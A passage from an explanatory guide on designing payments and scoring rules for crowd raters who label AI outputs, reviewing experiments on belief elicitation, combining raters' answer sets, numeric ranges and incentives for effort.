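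The payment affected what people ticked in the experiments, but nobody measured their beliefs, so we don't know whether they ticked the answers they believed possible. Shah and colleagues also didn't combine several raters' sets to see whether the resulting labels were more accurate than labels from single choices. They call the experiments preliminary and left that comparison for later work.

### Combining several raters' sets

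The simplest way to combine sets is to count ticks and choose the answer with the most. This gives a rater who ticks five of six animals as much influence over each of them as a rater who ticks only one has over that one. *Candidate labeling for crowd learning* (Beñaran-Muñoz, Hernández-González and Pérez, 2018) instead divides one vote equally among a rater's ticks, so each of two ticked answers gets half a vote. In one of the paper's simulations, it took at least ten raters giving single choices to match the accuracy of five raters giving sets. But the simulated raters filled a set by drawing several answers at random from their own beliefs, while a single choice was one such draw. Each set therefore contained more information by design, and real raters may give less informative sets. The Chung experiment described earlier is better evidence that letting raters tick several answers can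 reduce the number of raters needed, although it measured how well crowds predict disagreement, not whether they find a correct answer.

Allouche, Lang and Yger (2021), in *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting*, reanalysed the three Mechanical Turk datasets to test whether small sets deserve more weight. They first computed the chance that an answer drawn at random from a rater's set is the right one. This chance fell as sets grew, which they take as confirmation that small sets are more reliable. But some of the fall is arithmetic. If 60% of single ticks are right, a random draw from a pair cannot match that, because it is right at most half the time even when every pair contains the right answer.

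The comparison of voting rules is more informative. Allouche and colleagues drew groups of raters of various sizes and applied three rules:

1. Count every tick equally.
2. Divide one vote equally among a rater's ticks.
3. Estimate each rater's reliability from the size of their set, and weight their ticks accordingly.

The second rule was slightly more accurate than the first on all three tasks, mainly in small groups. The third rule was clearly more accurate on animals and languages, especially in larger groups, but not on textures.

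The third rule estimates a rater's reliability as *p* = (*m* − 1 − *k*)/(*m* − 2), where *m* is the number of options and *k* the number of ticks, and gives each tick a weight of ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. With six options, each tick has a weight of 1.1 if the rater ticks two, 0 if three and −1.1 if four. A single tick would have infinite weight, so Allouche and colleagues cap it. The negative weights arise because the model assumes that raters omit the right answer as often as they include any given wrong one. This assumption poorly describes a careful rater who ticks four animals after ruling out two, since the right answer is probably among the four. Splitting one vote is a safer default for requesters who haven't tested the alternatives on their own data.

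Both weighted rules do badly when uninformed raters are confident and experts are hesitant. They also do badly when raters who don't know the answer tick only one option to finish quickly, though a payment that rewards honest sets should at least make this less common. Allouche and colleagues did not compare the sets with single-choice labels, so their results don't show which format a requester should use.

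### When more than one answer is acceptable

The payments above assume that each gold question has one right answer, but questions about AI outputs often have several defensible ones. Sets are also useful there because they let raters give every answer they consider reasonable. Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, and choose a judge by how often it agrees with human raters. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared judges chosen using single-choice ratings with judges chosen using "response sets", in which raters tick every reasonable rating. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the judges chosen using single-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse.

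The problem comes from how people and models choose between answers they consider reasonable. Suppose human raters and a model all consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment. If the humans lean towards "not toxic" when they have to choose and the model leans towards "toxic", they will seem to disagree even though their sets of reasonable answers are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove, in the paper's first version, that you can't determine the raters' sets from single choices alone, even if nobody makes a mistake.

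That version uses the example of online comments that raters had labelled for toxicity. Each rater had chosen a single answer rather than a set, so Guerdan and colleagues varied an assumption about the share of raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" but would also have accepted "toxic". They checked how often each judge would agree with the raters about which comments to block. When the assumed share was between 0% and 20%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of five judges. At 40%, it matched the raters' decisions on only 42% of comments, while Mistral Small matched them on all. But Mistral Small had matched only 6% when the share was zero, so it probably called nearly everything toxic. The right choice of judge therefore depended on this share, which could not be measured from the single-choice answers.

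A simple remedy is to add a third option to a yes-or-no form, such as "both are reasonable", and tell raters to use it whenever it applies. The three options cover every possible set of answers, so a rater needs only one click. In simulations, one rating per item on this form worked as well for choosing judges as three ratings per item on the ordinary form. The payment rules of Shah and colleagues don't carry over directly, because when two answers are right there is no single gold answer to check a set against. A requester could still use those rules by asking raters to predict which option an expert panel will choose.

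### Ranges for numeric questions

For a question such as "How many minutes will an experienced programmer need for this task?", a list of boxes is impractical. Raters can instead give a range that they think has, say, an 80% chance of containing the answer. Paying a bonus whenever the range contains the answer encourages raters to give very wide ranges, so the payment must also fall as the range gets wider.

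The interval score does this. It is a penalty, so lower is better. If the requester wants ranges that miss with probability α, the penalty for a range from *l* to *u* is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance from the range to the true value).

The distance is zero if the range contains the true value. The multiplier is 10 for an 80% range (where α is 0.2), 4 for a 50% range and 20 for a 90% range.

Suppose a rater thinks the task will take between 40 and 60 minutes, with every value equally likely. The requester asks for an 80% range and later times a programmer doing the task.

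| Range | Penalty if 50 minutes | Penalty if 59 minutes | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 42–58 | 16 | 26 | **18** |
| 44–56 | 12 | 42 | 20 |

The honest 80% range is 42 to 58, which leaves a 10% chance on each side. Raising the upper end by a minute adds 1 to the penalty for width, but reduces the penalty for missing by 10 if the true value lies beyond the new end. This lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of a value above the range is more than 10%. The same reasoning determines the lower end, and it applies whatever the shape of the rater's probability distribution.

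If raters could be off by a factor of ten rather than a few units, the requester can apply the formula to the logarithms of the numbers. A range from 100 to 200 then costs the rater as much as one from 1,000 to 2,000.

The requester can turn the penalty into a payment by deducting it from an allowance. As with the logarithmic rule, stopping payments at zero once the allowance runs out would distort the rater's incentive. Even if answers must lie between 0 and 120 minutes, the worst penalty is 1,200, far above the 18 that the rater in the example expects. An allowance large enough to cover every case would therefore be mostly guaranteed pay.

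### Two guesses instead of a range

Ugander, Drapeau and Guestrin, in *The Wisdom of Multiple Guesses*, propose asking the rater for two guesses, which is easier to explain. The requester deducts the distance between the true value and the closer guess from the rater's payment. The less sure the rater is, the further apart the two guesses will be.

In the example, the best guesses are 45 and 55 minutes, which miss by 2.5 minutes on average. Guessing 50 twice, or 40 and 60, misses by 5 minutes on average. The lower guess matters only when the true value is below the midpoint between the guesses, so it should be the median of the rater's belief about values below that midpoint. Likewise, the upper guess should be the median of the belief about values above it. If the belief is symmetric, the midpoint is the overall median, and the guesses are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the belief. An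 interval score for a 50% range elicits the same two numbers.

This result requires the rater's beliefs to be symmetric and "log-concave", a class that includes the normal and uniform distributions. Raters with lopsided beliefs will guess at other percentiles. Outside the log-concave class, two quite different pairs of guesses can be equally good. The requester can't tell which kind of belief a rater has.

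Ugander and colleagues use the midpoint of the two guesses as the rater's estimate and the gap between them as a measure of doubt. They average the estimates, weighting each by one over its squared gap. If one rater guesses 45 and 55 and another guesses 50 and 90, the weighted average is about 51, compared with 60 if both count equally. Overconfidence doesn't distort the average if everyone is overconfident to the same degree, because halving every gap leaves the relative weights unchanged. But if the gaps don't reflect how much people know, weighting can make the average less accurate.

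They tested this by asking 200 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate the number of dots in images, with one, two or three guesses per image. Among the 171 who finished with points left, weighted estimates from two guesses had significantly lower squared error than unweighted single guesses on images with more than 50 dots, for both averages and medians. When the analysis included the 29 who had run out of points, the improvement in the average was no longer significant. Below 50 dots the medians did worse, because the game required two different whole numbers. Someone sure that there were 27 dots had to enter 26 and 27 or 27 and 28, so their midpoint was off by half a dot. A third guess brought no clear benefit.

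The comparison changed both the number of guesses and the weighting, so some of the gain may come simply from averaging two guesses by the same person.

In a second experiment, another 200 people used both the two-guess method and the interval score for a 50% range. Of these, 149 finished with points left. The true number fell inside their ranges 39.5% of the time and between their two guesses 37.7% of the time, instead of the intended 50%, so people were about equally overconfident under both methods. The combined estimates did not differ significantly in accuracy, and response times were similar, though the instructions for the interval score took slightly longer to read.

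Asking for two guesses is therefore reasonable when a requester wants quick estimates from a crowd and mainly needs to know whose answer to trust. The interval score is better when the range itself matters, as when a developer needs a time limit that 90% of tasks will meet. It lets the requester set the coverage without assuming anything about the shape of raters' beliefs.

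## How people respond to these payments, and how to explain them

In theory, raters do best under the payment rules in the last three sections by reporting what they believe. It is hard to test whether people respond as intended, because nobody can see a rater's belief and compare it with the report. Experimenters get round this by telling people a probability and then asking them to report it. If someone is told there is an 80% chance that a computer picked a red urn and then reports 65%, something other than their belief has probably shaped the report.

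### Showing people the payoffs

Danz and colleagues ran such a test on students in Pittsburgh. In each of ten rounds, participants learned the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that the computer had picked the red urn. They reported that chance on a slider, then revised their report after seeing one ball from the chosen urn and again after seeing a second. Two of each participant's 30 reports counted for payment under the binarized rule, each with an $8 prize.

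Every participant read that their most accurate guess gave them the largest chance of winning. Four groups of about 60 people differed in what else they learned. The first group saw the chance of winning under each colour, updated as they moved the slider. The second also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one, using any belief the participant typed in. The third read a description of the rule without any payoff numbers, and the fourth received no details. The table shows how often the first report in a round differed from the chance participants had just read.

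| Information about the payment | All rounds | True chance 50% | Any other chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs on screen | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Payoffs and a calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Rule in words, no numbers | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| Only that honesty pays best | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

With the payoffs on screen, the average misreport was off by 17 points, and 85% of participants misreported at least once. The rate of misreporting didn't fall over the ten rounds, even though participants saw their results after each one.

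Most of the extra misreports were too close to 50%. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of reports in the payoff group fell between the true chance and 50%, compared with 6% in the group without details. Reports that were too extreme rose much less, from 11% to 17%. Reports also shifted toward 50% when participants had to work out the chance from the balls they had seen, which is closer to real rating work. When the correct answer was well away from both 50% and certainty, 11.6% of reports in the payoff group were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without details.

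### Why reports move toward 50%

Risk aversion was the traditional explanation for cautious reports under the quadratic rule, but it should not affect reports under the binarized rule, because the prize is fixed. To check this, Danz and colleagues measured participants' attitudes to risk by having them choose between sure amounts and lotteries. Risk-averse participants were no more likely than others to misreport or to shift their reports toward 50%.

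A more likely cause is that people look at the two chances on the screen without combining them. When the true chance of red is 80%, the screen shows that an honest report gives a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue, while a report of 50% gives 75% in both cases. It doesn't show that the honest report wins more often overall. Some participants wrote afterwards that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn came up.

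The calculator did show the overall chance, and misreports at chances other than 50% fell from 53% to 40%. From these rates, Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the payoff group's misreports to a failure to combine the chances. They attribute another 38% to causes unrelated to the payoffs, such as confusion about the task, because people without payoff details misreported too. The remaining 37% comes from something else about the payoffs, perhaps a wish for a decent chance under either colour. The split is rough, because some people may have ignored the calculator.

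To see whether the payoffs alone produce this pattern, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They showed 162 people 11 pairs of lottery tickets, one red and one blue in each pair, with the same chances of winning as the binarized rule gives. Participants knew the chance that the red ticket would count, which was either 20% or 30%, and picked the pair they wanted. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% picked a more even pair and 20% picked a more lopsided one. When it had a 30% chance, 38% picked a more even pair and 19% picked a more lopsided one.

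This is a demanding test, because choosing the pair next to the best one costs participants very little, and nobody told them which pair was best. But if people were indifferent, their choices should have scattered in both directions. At 30%, two pairs were more even than the best one and three were more lopsided, yet twice as many people chose a more even pair as chose a more lopsided one.

Cautious reports can distort comparisons between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which participants added numbers and then estimated their chance of ranking first among four. Without payoff details, women put their chance of being first 15 points lower than men who had performed equally well. With payoff details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. But only 142 people took part, and the 11-point difference between the gaps has a standard error of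 about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. A requester who compares the confidence of junior and senior raters could find the same distortion.

Reports can also shrink toward an uninformative middle when participants see no payoff numbers. *Compressed Beliefs* (Zihlmann, 2026) withheld those numbers and varied only how the form divided up the possible answers. When the form had two boxes, one for ranking first in a group of four and one for not ranking first, participants gave themselves a 38% chance of first place on average. When it had a box for each of the four ranks, they gave first place 22%. People seem to start from an equal split, 50% for two boxes and 25% for four, and move too little from there. The same manipulation shifted reports about urns, football-style bets on a team's victory and German households' inflation forecasts.

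Zihlmann models the report as a weighted average, (1 − α) × belief + α × default, where the default is the equal split. The weight α is then the gap between the reports on the two forms divided by the gap between their defaults, here (38 − 22)/(50 − 25), or 0.64. Solving for the belief on either form gives about 17%, so people who looked overconfident on the first form were underconfident. The calculation assumes that people give the default the same weight on both forms, and a weight of 0.64 is large enough for a modest violation of that assumption to matter.

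### Experiments that found little misreporting

The Pittsburgh results have influenced how economists elicit beliefs, but there is little independent confirmation from new participants. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias by reanalysing the original data. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered an experiment to be run with 140 new participants at a conference, but only eight people took part.

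Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. Students at Ohio State University took part over Zoom, answering 11 questions alone and again in pairs. Each pair had to agree on an answer in a chat window, so the researchers could see what people believed and whether they reported something else. The binarized rule and the choice list each had 122 participants, and 63 others received no payoff details.

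Another 60 people faced a linear rule. This is the proportional rule from the first section, except that it pays in chances of winning, so it rewards exaggeration. The table shows the share of correct answers to two easy questions: the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar of 20 that has 12 red ones, and the chance of a coin landing on a given side.

| Question | Choice list | Binarized rule | No payoff details | Linear rule |
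|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jar (60%), alone | 91.7% | 96.6% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Jar (60%), in pairs | 94.8% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Coin (50%), alone | 91.5% | 84.8% | 93.7% | 79.7% |
| Coin (50%), in pairs | 98.3% | 93.1% | 100% | 100% |

Under the rule in the linear column, an honest report of 60% on the jar question wins 52% of the time, while a report of 100% wins 60% of the time. Nearly everyone was honest anyway, since most people simply give the answer they know when a question is easy. The high scores in the other columns therefore don't show that the payments were working.

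The chats contained few signs of manipulation. Eight of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule departed at least once from a belief they had stated, compared with three of 61 with the choice list and none of 31 without payoff details. Pairs under the binarized rule also experimented more with the payoff display, mostly on questions they found hard. Whatever the payment, at least 93% of pairs gave a wrong answer when asked to update a probability after two draws from a jar. Healy and Kagel attribute those errors to confusion.

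Several differences could explain the disagreement with the Pittsburgh results. The two easy questions had answers of 50% and 60%, so reports could barely shift toward 50%, whereas Danz and colleagues found most misreporting at 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. Healy and Kagel had people type a number, while the Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, which makes it harder to enter an exact value. Healy and Kagel also suspect that the Pittsburgh screen displayed the true probability too small and that the payoff figures distracted people from it.

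Results from the groups that saw no payoff details suggest that the form matters. The Pittsburgh group got 22% of its reports wrong, compared with 6% to 8% on the two easy questions in Ohio. Neither group saw payoff numbers, so those numbers can't have caused the gap. Both experiments used university students, so a difference in population is an unlikely explanation too.

Healy and Kagel then tried their version of the Pittsburgh task on Prolific, an online recruitment site, with about 100 people in each of five designs. They conclude that the results are sensitive to the interface, and ask readers not to call their study a failed replication because they changed the instructions, the payment scale and the way people entered answers. The Pittsburgh findings therefore show that a payoff display can distort reports badly, especially on a slider and away from 50%, but not that every use of the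 binarized rule will distort them.

### Paying for accuracy or simply asking

If people are mostly honest without a carefully designed payment, the requester could pay a flat fee instead. *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon, 2021) compared the two approaches on 470 American Mechanical Turk workers. One group received 20 cents for each part of the task, whatever they reported. The other two groups could win 40 cents per part, one under the binarized rule and the other under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which compares the report with a randomly drawn chance of winning. The instructions explained each rule in words, without a payoff table, and said that accurate reports gave the best chance of the bonus.

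| | Flat fee | Becker-DeGroot-Marschak | Binarized rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right on events with known odds | 59.5% | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Average error on those events | 11.3 points | 12.8 points | 11.3 points |
| Questions about the payment answered correctly first time | 72% | 47% | 73% |
| Time spent on the payment instructions and quiz | 66 seconds | 156 seconds | 161 seconds |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The quiz questions differed between groups, so the scores in the third row are only roughly comparable, but workers also rated the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure as the hardest to understand. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, had ranked the binarized rule as more complex than that procedure, so how the rule is explained probably matters as much as its mathematics. Their survey of elicitation methods found that complex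 methods seem to produce biases as serious as those from simply asking people what they believe.

Payment mattered more on questions that took some thought. Workers also judged whether four political and historical statements were true, and whether another participant had judged them correctly. The share of answers at exactly 50% was lower under the binarized rule than under the flat fee, by 8.5 percentage points for the statements and 13.8 for other people's judgments. The share on the correct side of 50% was about 9 points higher in both cases.

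Some of that rise is automatic, because a report of 50% can never be on the correct side. If people had moved away from 50% in random directions, half of them would have ended up on the correct side, which accounts for about 4 points of the rise on the statements and 7 on other people's judgments. The rest of the rise suggests that some workers who would have answered 50% for a flat fee knew something. Burdea and Woon attribute the result to effort, arguing that the bonus gave people a reason to form a belief.

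*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), a newer experiment, is less favourable to the paid methods. The binarized rule led to larger errors than unpaid introspection, where people are asked what they think without being rewarded for accuracy. The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both took participants more time and effort. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research network that published the paper, reports that people who were good with probabilities made smaller errors under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, but not under the binarized rule.

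In both online experiments, paying for accuracy brought no average gain when people could calculate the answer from what they had just read. Raters rarely get such questions. Judging whether a program has a bug is more like judging the political statements, where people have to search their memory and weigh what they find. The binarized rule helped with those statements, but that result comes from four statements and small bonuses. Better-designed payments for effort might do more, as the next section discusses.

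Payment also mattered less than who the workers were. Burdea and Woon first gave workers six basic probability questions, such as the chance of rolling an even number on a die. Workers who got more than half right, passed an attention check and had a college degree were exactly right 87% of the time under the flat fee. Low scores on the probability questions were associated with a drop of 43 points, much larger than the difference made by any payment rule.

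### Whether to withhold the numbers

Danz and colleagues' data support telling people only that honesty pays best, but the researchers are uneasy about doing so, because an incentive is meant to draw people toward honest reports and a payment that works better when its details are hidden isn't doing that. Their students didn't seem to mind not being told. The instructions offered the payment details on request at the end, and one of the 60 students asked.

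Raters who depend on the bonus for part of their income have a stronger claim to know how the requester calculates it. They also need any reassurance about honest reporting to be true. Under the binarized rule, a requester can truthfully say that an honest report gives raters the highest overall chance of winning. Saying that they have nothing to gain by reporting anything else would go too far, because some people would willingly give up a percentage point of that chance to make their odds more even whichever of the two answers is correct. Under a flat bonus per correct answer, telling raters that an exact probability earns more would deceive them.

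Withholding the payoff numbers may also stop working as people gain experience. Danz and colleagues gave a fifth group of 60 people no payoff details at the start, but after each round showed them the chance of winning that their reports had earned. Misreports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When the true chance wasn't 50%, they rose from 20% to 41%.

Danz and colleagues treat this as the same bias toward the centre, but their breakdown doesn't support that. In the last two rounds, when the true chance wasn't 50%, 27.5% of reports were too extreme and 8.7% had moved toward the middle. Perhaps people whose more likely colour had just come up noticed that a bolder report would have earned more. These figures come from about 70 reports, so the direction is uncertain, but the rise in misreporting is clearer. Raters who do the same work for months will see far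 more of their results than these students did, and will discuss them with each other.

Explaining the rule in words is a way to be open without showing people numbers at every decision. In the version that did this, participants learned that the computer would draw two random numbers. They won if the urn was red and their report was above the smaller number, or if the urn was blue and their report was below the larger one. This is the full binarized rule, so anyone who wants the payoffs can calculate them. The misreporting rate was 24.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate in the version without any details.

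Healy gives similar advice for choice lists: explain the payment in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, and keep it off the decision screen. A requester can go further and include a payoff table in the linked explanation, so that raters can look up all the details while the work screen shows only the item and the answer box. During the work, raters can see which answers were right and how well their confidence matched their accuracy, with an itemised bonus statement at the end of each batch. These experiments didn't test that arrangement over months of work, so a requester should watch whether reported confidence drifts after the first few bonus statements.

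### Instructions, checks and practice

Instructions for a rater under the binarized rule could read:

> Type a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that this answer is correct. 100 means you are certain it is correct, 0 means you are certain it is wrong, and 50 means you think it is equally likely to be correct or wrong. Your honest best estimate gives you the highest overall chance of winning the $8 bonus. The full payment rule is on the linked page.

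Raters can enter a number more precisely by typing it in a box than by using a slider. Requesters should keep the same set of answer options throughout a project, because Zihlmann's results imply that 40% on a two-option form can reflect a different belief from 40% on a four-option form. For predictions about other people, Healy recommends asking how likely one randomly chosen person is to give an answer, rather than what percentage of people will give it. A rater's belief about a percentage is a distribution over possible values, so when the rater gives a single number, the requester can't tell whether it is the average or the most likely value.

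Comprehension questions should begin with the scale. Burdea and Woon explained it with a table similar to the sample wording above, then asked five questions about it. Workers answered 76% of the questions correctly on the first attempt, but a third of the workers got at least one question wrong twice. Those workers might report 30 when they mean that an answer is probably right, and no payment can correct that misunderstanding. The check stays short if workers get two attempts at each question, with a reminder after the first error and the correct answer after the second.

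A second check can use events with known odds. For example, Burdea and Woon asked how likely a die is to show six or less. A rater who doesn't answer 100% isn't paying attention or doesn't understand the form. Requesters should include a few events with chances far from 50%, such as 20% and 80%, since the Pittsburgh students went wrong on those. If many raters answer 30% and 70% instead, the display or the instructions should be fixed before the real items begin. Running this pilot with and without payoff numbers on the screen shows whether the numbers cause the errors.

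Raters who still struggle may do better with a sequence of simple choices. In the clock form, the offered chance of winning rises until the person switches. In *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, this was more accurate than asking for a number when enough participants were naïve about the procedure. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less information. For example, if a requester will send an answer to an expert whenever a rater is less than 80% sure, the form can ask only whether the rater is above or below 80%, and the requester can put all of the incentive on that boundary.

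Adding a few practice questions is not enough, because experience alone helped little in these experiments. When payoffs were shown on the screen, people did not improve over ten rounds, even though they saw the results after each one. The calculator mainly helped people who did well on a test of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In Burdea and Woon's experiment, workers answered three paid questions that had the same correct probabilities as unpaid hypothetical questions they had answered earlier. The share of exact answers was 12 to 16 percentage points lower on the paid questions in every payment group. Fatigue may explain the drop, but answering without feedback did not prepare people even for nearly identical questions a few minutes later.

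A calibration game gives raters the feedback that those trials lacked. The rater states a probability for each of about 100 items whose answers the requester knows, then sees a summary such as "You were right on 30 of the 40 answers you marked 90%." A second round with new items shows whether the rater's stated probabilities now match their accuracy more closely. The summary should leave out what each report would have earned, because of the effect that payoff feedback had in Pittsburgh.

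Questions about dice and urns test whether people report a probability they already know, while a calibration game tests whether they know how often they are right. A rater can answer the dice and urn questions perfectly and still be badly overconfident about code. None of these experiments tested whether calibration training on one kind of item carries over to another, so requesters should draw practice items from the work raters will do, and test raters again when that work changes, for example from checking code to checking medical advice.

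## Paying for effort as well as honesty

A proper scoring rule rewards raters for reporting their beliefs honestly, even if they haven't looked at the item. A rater who skims a program, has no idea whether it works and reports 50% is being honest. To get a better answer, the requester must make reading the program worth the rater's time, and proper rules differ greatly in how well they do that.

Suppose a rater starts at 50% and can become 80% sure of one answer or the other by reading for 30 seconds. Under the quadratic rule, with payments between 0 and 1, reading raises the expected payment by 0.09, from 0.75 to 0.84. With a flat bonus of 1 for being on the right side of 50%, reading raises it by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80.

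At $8 an hour, 30 seconds of a rater's time is worth about 6.7 cents. To cover that, the maximum bonus per question must be at least 74 cents under the quadratic rule but only 22 cents under the flat bonus. If one question in ten is gold and raters can't tell which, the maximum for each gold question must be ten times as high.

The flat bonus achieves this by giving up information, since it reveals only which side of 50% the rater is on.

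### The strongest incentive to look

As in the earlier section on single probabilities, *G*(*p*) is the most that a rater with belief *p* can expect to earn. Looking will move the rater's belief up or down, and the reward for looking is the average of *G* over the possible new beliefs minus *G* at the old one. This reward comes entirely from the bend in *G*. The quadratic rule spreads the bend evenly from 0% to 100%. Under the flat bonus, *G* is V-shaped, with the whole bend at 50%, where this rater's belief starts.

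Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, prove that a V is the best shape when payments have a fixed range and the rater either looks or doesn't. Its point should be at the prior, the belief the rater holds before looking. If μ is the prior and *q* the belief after looking, the largest possible reward for looking, as a share of the maximum payment, is

E[max(*q* − μ, 0)] / max(μ, 1 − μ).

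In the example, *q* is 30 points above the prior half the time, so the reward is 0.15/0.5, or 0.30.

The position of the V's point matters when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose 80% of an AI system's answers are correct and raters know it. Under the flat bonus, a rater can call every answer correct and earn an average of 0.80 without reading any. If reading an answer would only change the rater's belief that it is correct to 90% or 60%, they would still call it correct, so reading earns them nothing extra. A V with its point at 80%, like the rule for scoring students' reviews described in the section on answer formats, fixes this because a rater who hasn't read the answer expects the same payment whatever they report.

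| Belief before looking | Belief after looking | Reward, flat bonus | Reward, quadratic rule | Reward, V at the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% or 20%, equally often | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 95% three times in four, otherwise 35% | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.141 |
| 80% | 90% two times in three, otherwise 60% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.083 |

The quadratic rule's reward for looking equals the variance of the rater's belief after looking. Li and colleagues show that if the best rule would pay *c* for looking, the quadratic rule pays at least *c*² and sometimes no more, as in the table's top row. But when *c* is small, no rule chosen without knowing the prior can guarantee much more. The quadratic rule is therefore a reasonable choice for a new task, and the requester can switch to a V after estimating the base rate from the first batch of gold questions. An error in that estimate lowers the reward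 for looking by at most three times the error.

A requester who also wants exact percentages can mix the two rules. Li and colleagues note that adding even a small share of a strictly proper rule to the V makes the combined rule strictly proper. With 90% V and 10% quadratic, the first rater's reward for reading is 0.279, nearly the 0.30 that the V alone gives. But a report that is 10 points off costs the rater only 0.1% of the maximum payment, so raters have almost no financial reason to choose the number carefully. An even mix pays 0.195 for reading and keeps half of the quadratic rule's already weak incentive for precision.

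### Rewarding precision

Many raters can choose how much to investigate, not just whether to. They can run another test, search for another source or reread a passage, and each extra step tells them a little more. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models this with a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. The rater can flip it as often as they like today, at a cost of *c* per flip, and then reports the chance that it will land heads tomorrow. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that all proper rules reward an accurate report of the rater's belief, but some reward precision more than others.

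After *n* flips of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, one more flip raises the expected payment by about *p*(1 − *p*)*G*″(*p*)/(2*n*²), where *G*″ measures how sharply *G* bends. The rater stops when this falls below *c*, which happens after about

√[*p*(1 − *p*)*G*″(*p*)/(2*c*)] flips.

Under a quadratic rule that pays up to $1, a rater estimating a fair coin's chance of heads stops after about 50 flips if each flip costs a hundredth of a cent. Raising the maximum to $100 increases this only to about 500 flips. The error in the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so halving it takes four times as many flips and sixteen times the bonus. Under any smooth rule, the bonus needed rises quickly as the estimate gets more precise.

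The choice of rule still affects the bill. Neyman and colleagues prove that when flips are cheap, the average error is proportional to an "incentivization index",

∫₀¹ [*x*(1 − *x*)/*G*″(*x*)]^(1/4) d*x*.

To compare rules fairly, they scale each one so that a rater who doesn't flip expects nothing and a perfectly informed rater earns the same average amount. The formula then gives these values:

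| Rule | Index (lower is better) | Extra money needed to match the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible rule | 0.253 | none |
| Logarithmic | 0.260 | about 13% |
| Quadratic | 0.279 | about 50% |
| Spherical | 0.296 | about 90% |

The best rule, like the logarithmic one, bends most sharply near 0% and 100%. If the requester cares far more about large errors than small ones, the best rule bends most near 50%. The comparison allows negative payments, which requesters can rarely collect. The logarithmic rule's advantage may therefore shrink once the form limits reports to 1–99%.

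These results are consistent with the case for a V. A V strongly rewards raters for taking a first look, but a rater who is already confident which side of the point they are on gains little from looking further. A V therefore suits short judgments that raters might otherwise skip through, while a smooth rule suits longer investigations in which the exact probability matters.

### Several judgments at once

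Rating forms often list several criteria for one item, and requesters usually score each one and average the scores. Li and colleagues show that averaging can remove most of the incentive for careful reading. Suppose a form lists ten possible faults, each present half the time, and a careful reading has only a 10% chance of settling each one. If the requester averages ten V-shaped scores, reading raises the expected payment by 0.05. If the requester scores only the fault that the rater is surest about, reading raises it by 0.33, because there is a 65% chance that the rater has settled at least one.

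In practice, raters could fill in the whole form and choose which criterion counts for payment. When faults have different base rates, this pays most for correctly spotting the rare ones. Li and colleagues prove that the best such rule provides at least an eighth of the largest possible incentive, whereas averaging scores across criteria falls further short of that maximum as the number of criteria grows.

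However, the proof assumes that raters read everything or nothing, whereas a real rater could stop after finding one clear fault. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) considers rules that pay raters only if they get enough tasks right, in a setting where they can decide separately how much work to put into each task.

For example, suppose a rater has three yes-or-no questions and can either guess each answer or work to find it for certain. If each right answer earns a third of the bonus, checking a question raises the rater's expected pay by a sixth of the bonus, or about 0.17. If the bonus is paid only for three right answers, checking all three instead of guessing raises the chance of earning it from 1/8 to 1, which is worth about 0.29 of the bonus per question. But as with the multiplicative bonus for skipping, one unlucky mistake can cost a careful rater the whole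 bonus.

The same paper considers a rule that adds up the scores for separate tasks, subtracts a fixed amount and limits the result to between zero and the budget. This rule also links the tasks, but the limits can make it improper, so the requester must choose the amount subtracted and the scoring rules for individual tasks together.

### Monitoring raters who compare AI responses

The rules above need true answers, but a comparison of two AI responses often has none. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models what a company can still learn about a rater's effort. In the model, the rater considers a pair carefully with probability η and answers as a randomly chosen careful person would. Otherwise the rater tosses a coin. The company wants a high η but can't observe it.

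The usual way to check a rater's effort is to have an expert label some of the same pairs of responses and count how often the two agree. If the expert judges as other careful people do, and 95% of careful people prefer the same response, a careful rater agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time and a rater who tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. If only 60% prefer it, the careful rater agrees 52% of the time, hardly more than the coin-tosser. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked pairs to separate good raters from poor ones reliably, which is so many per rater that a company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

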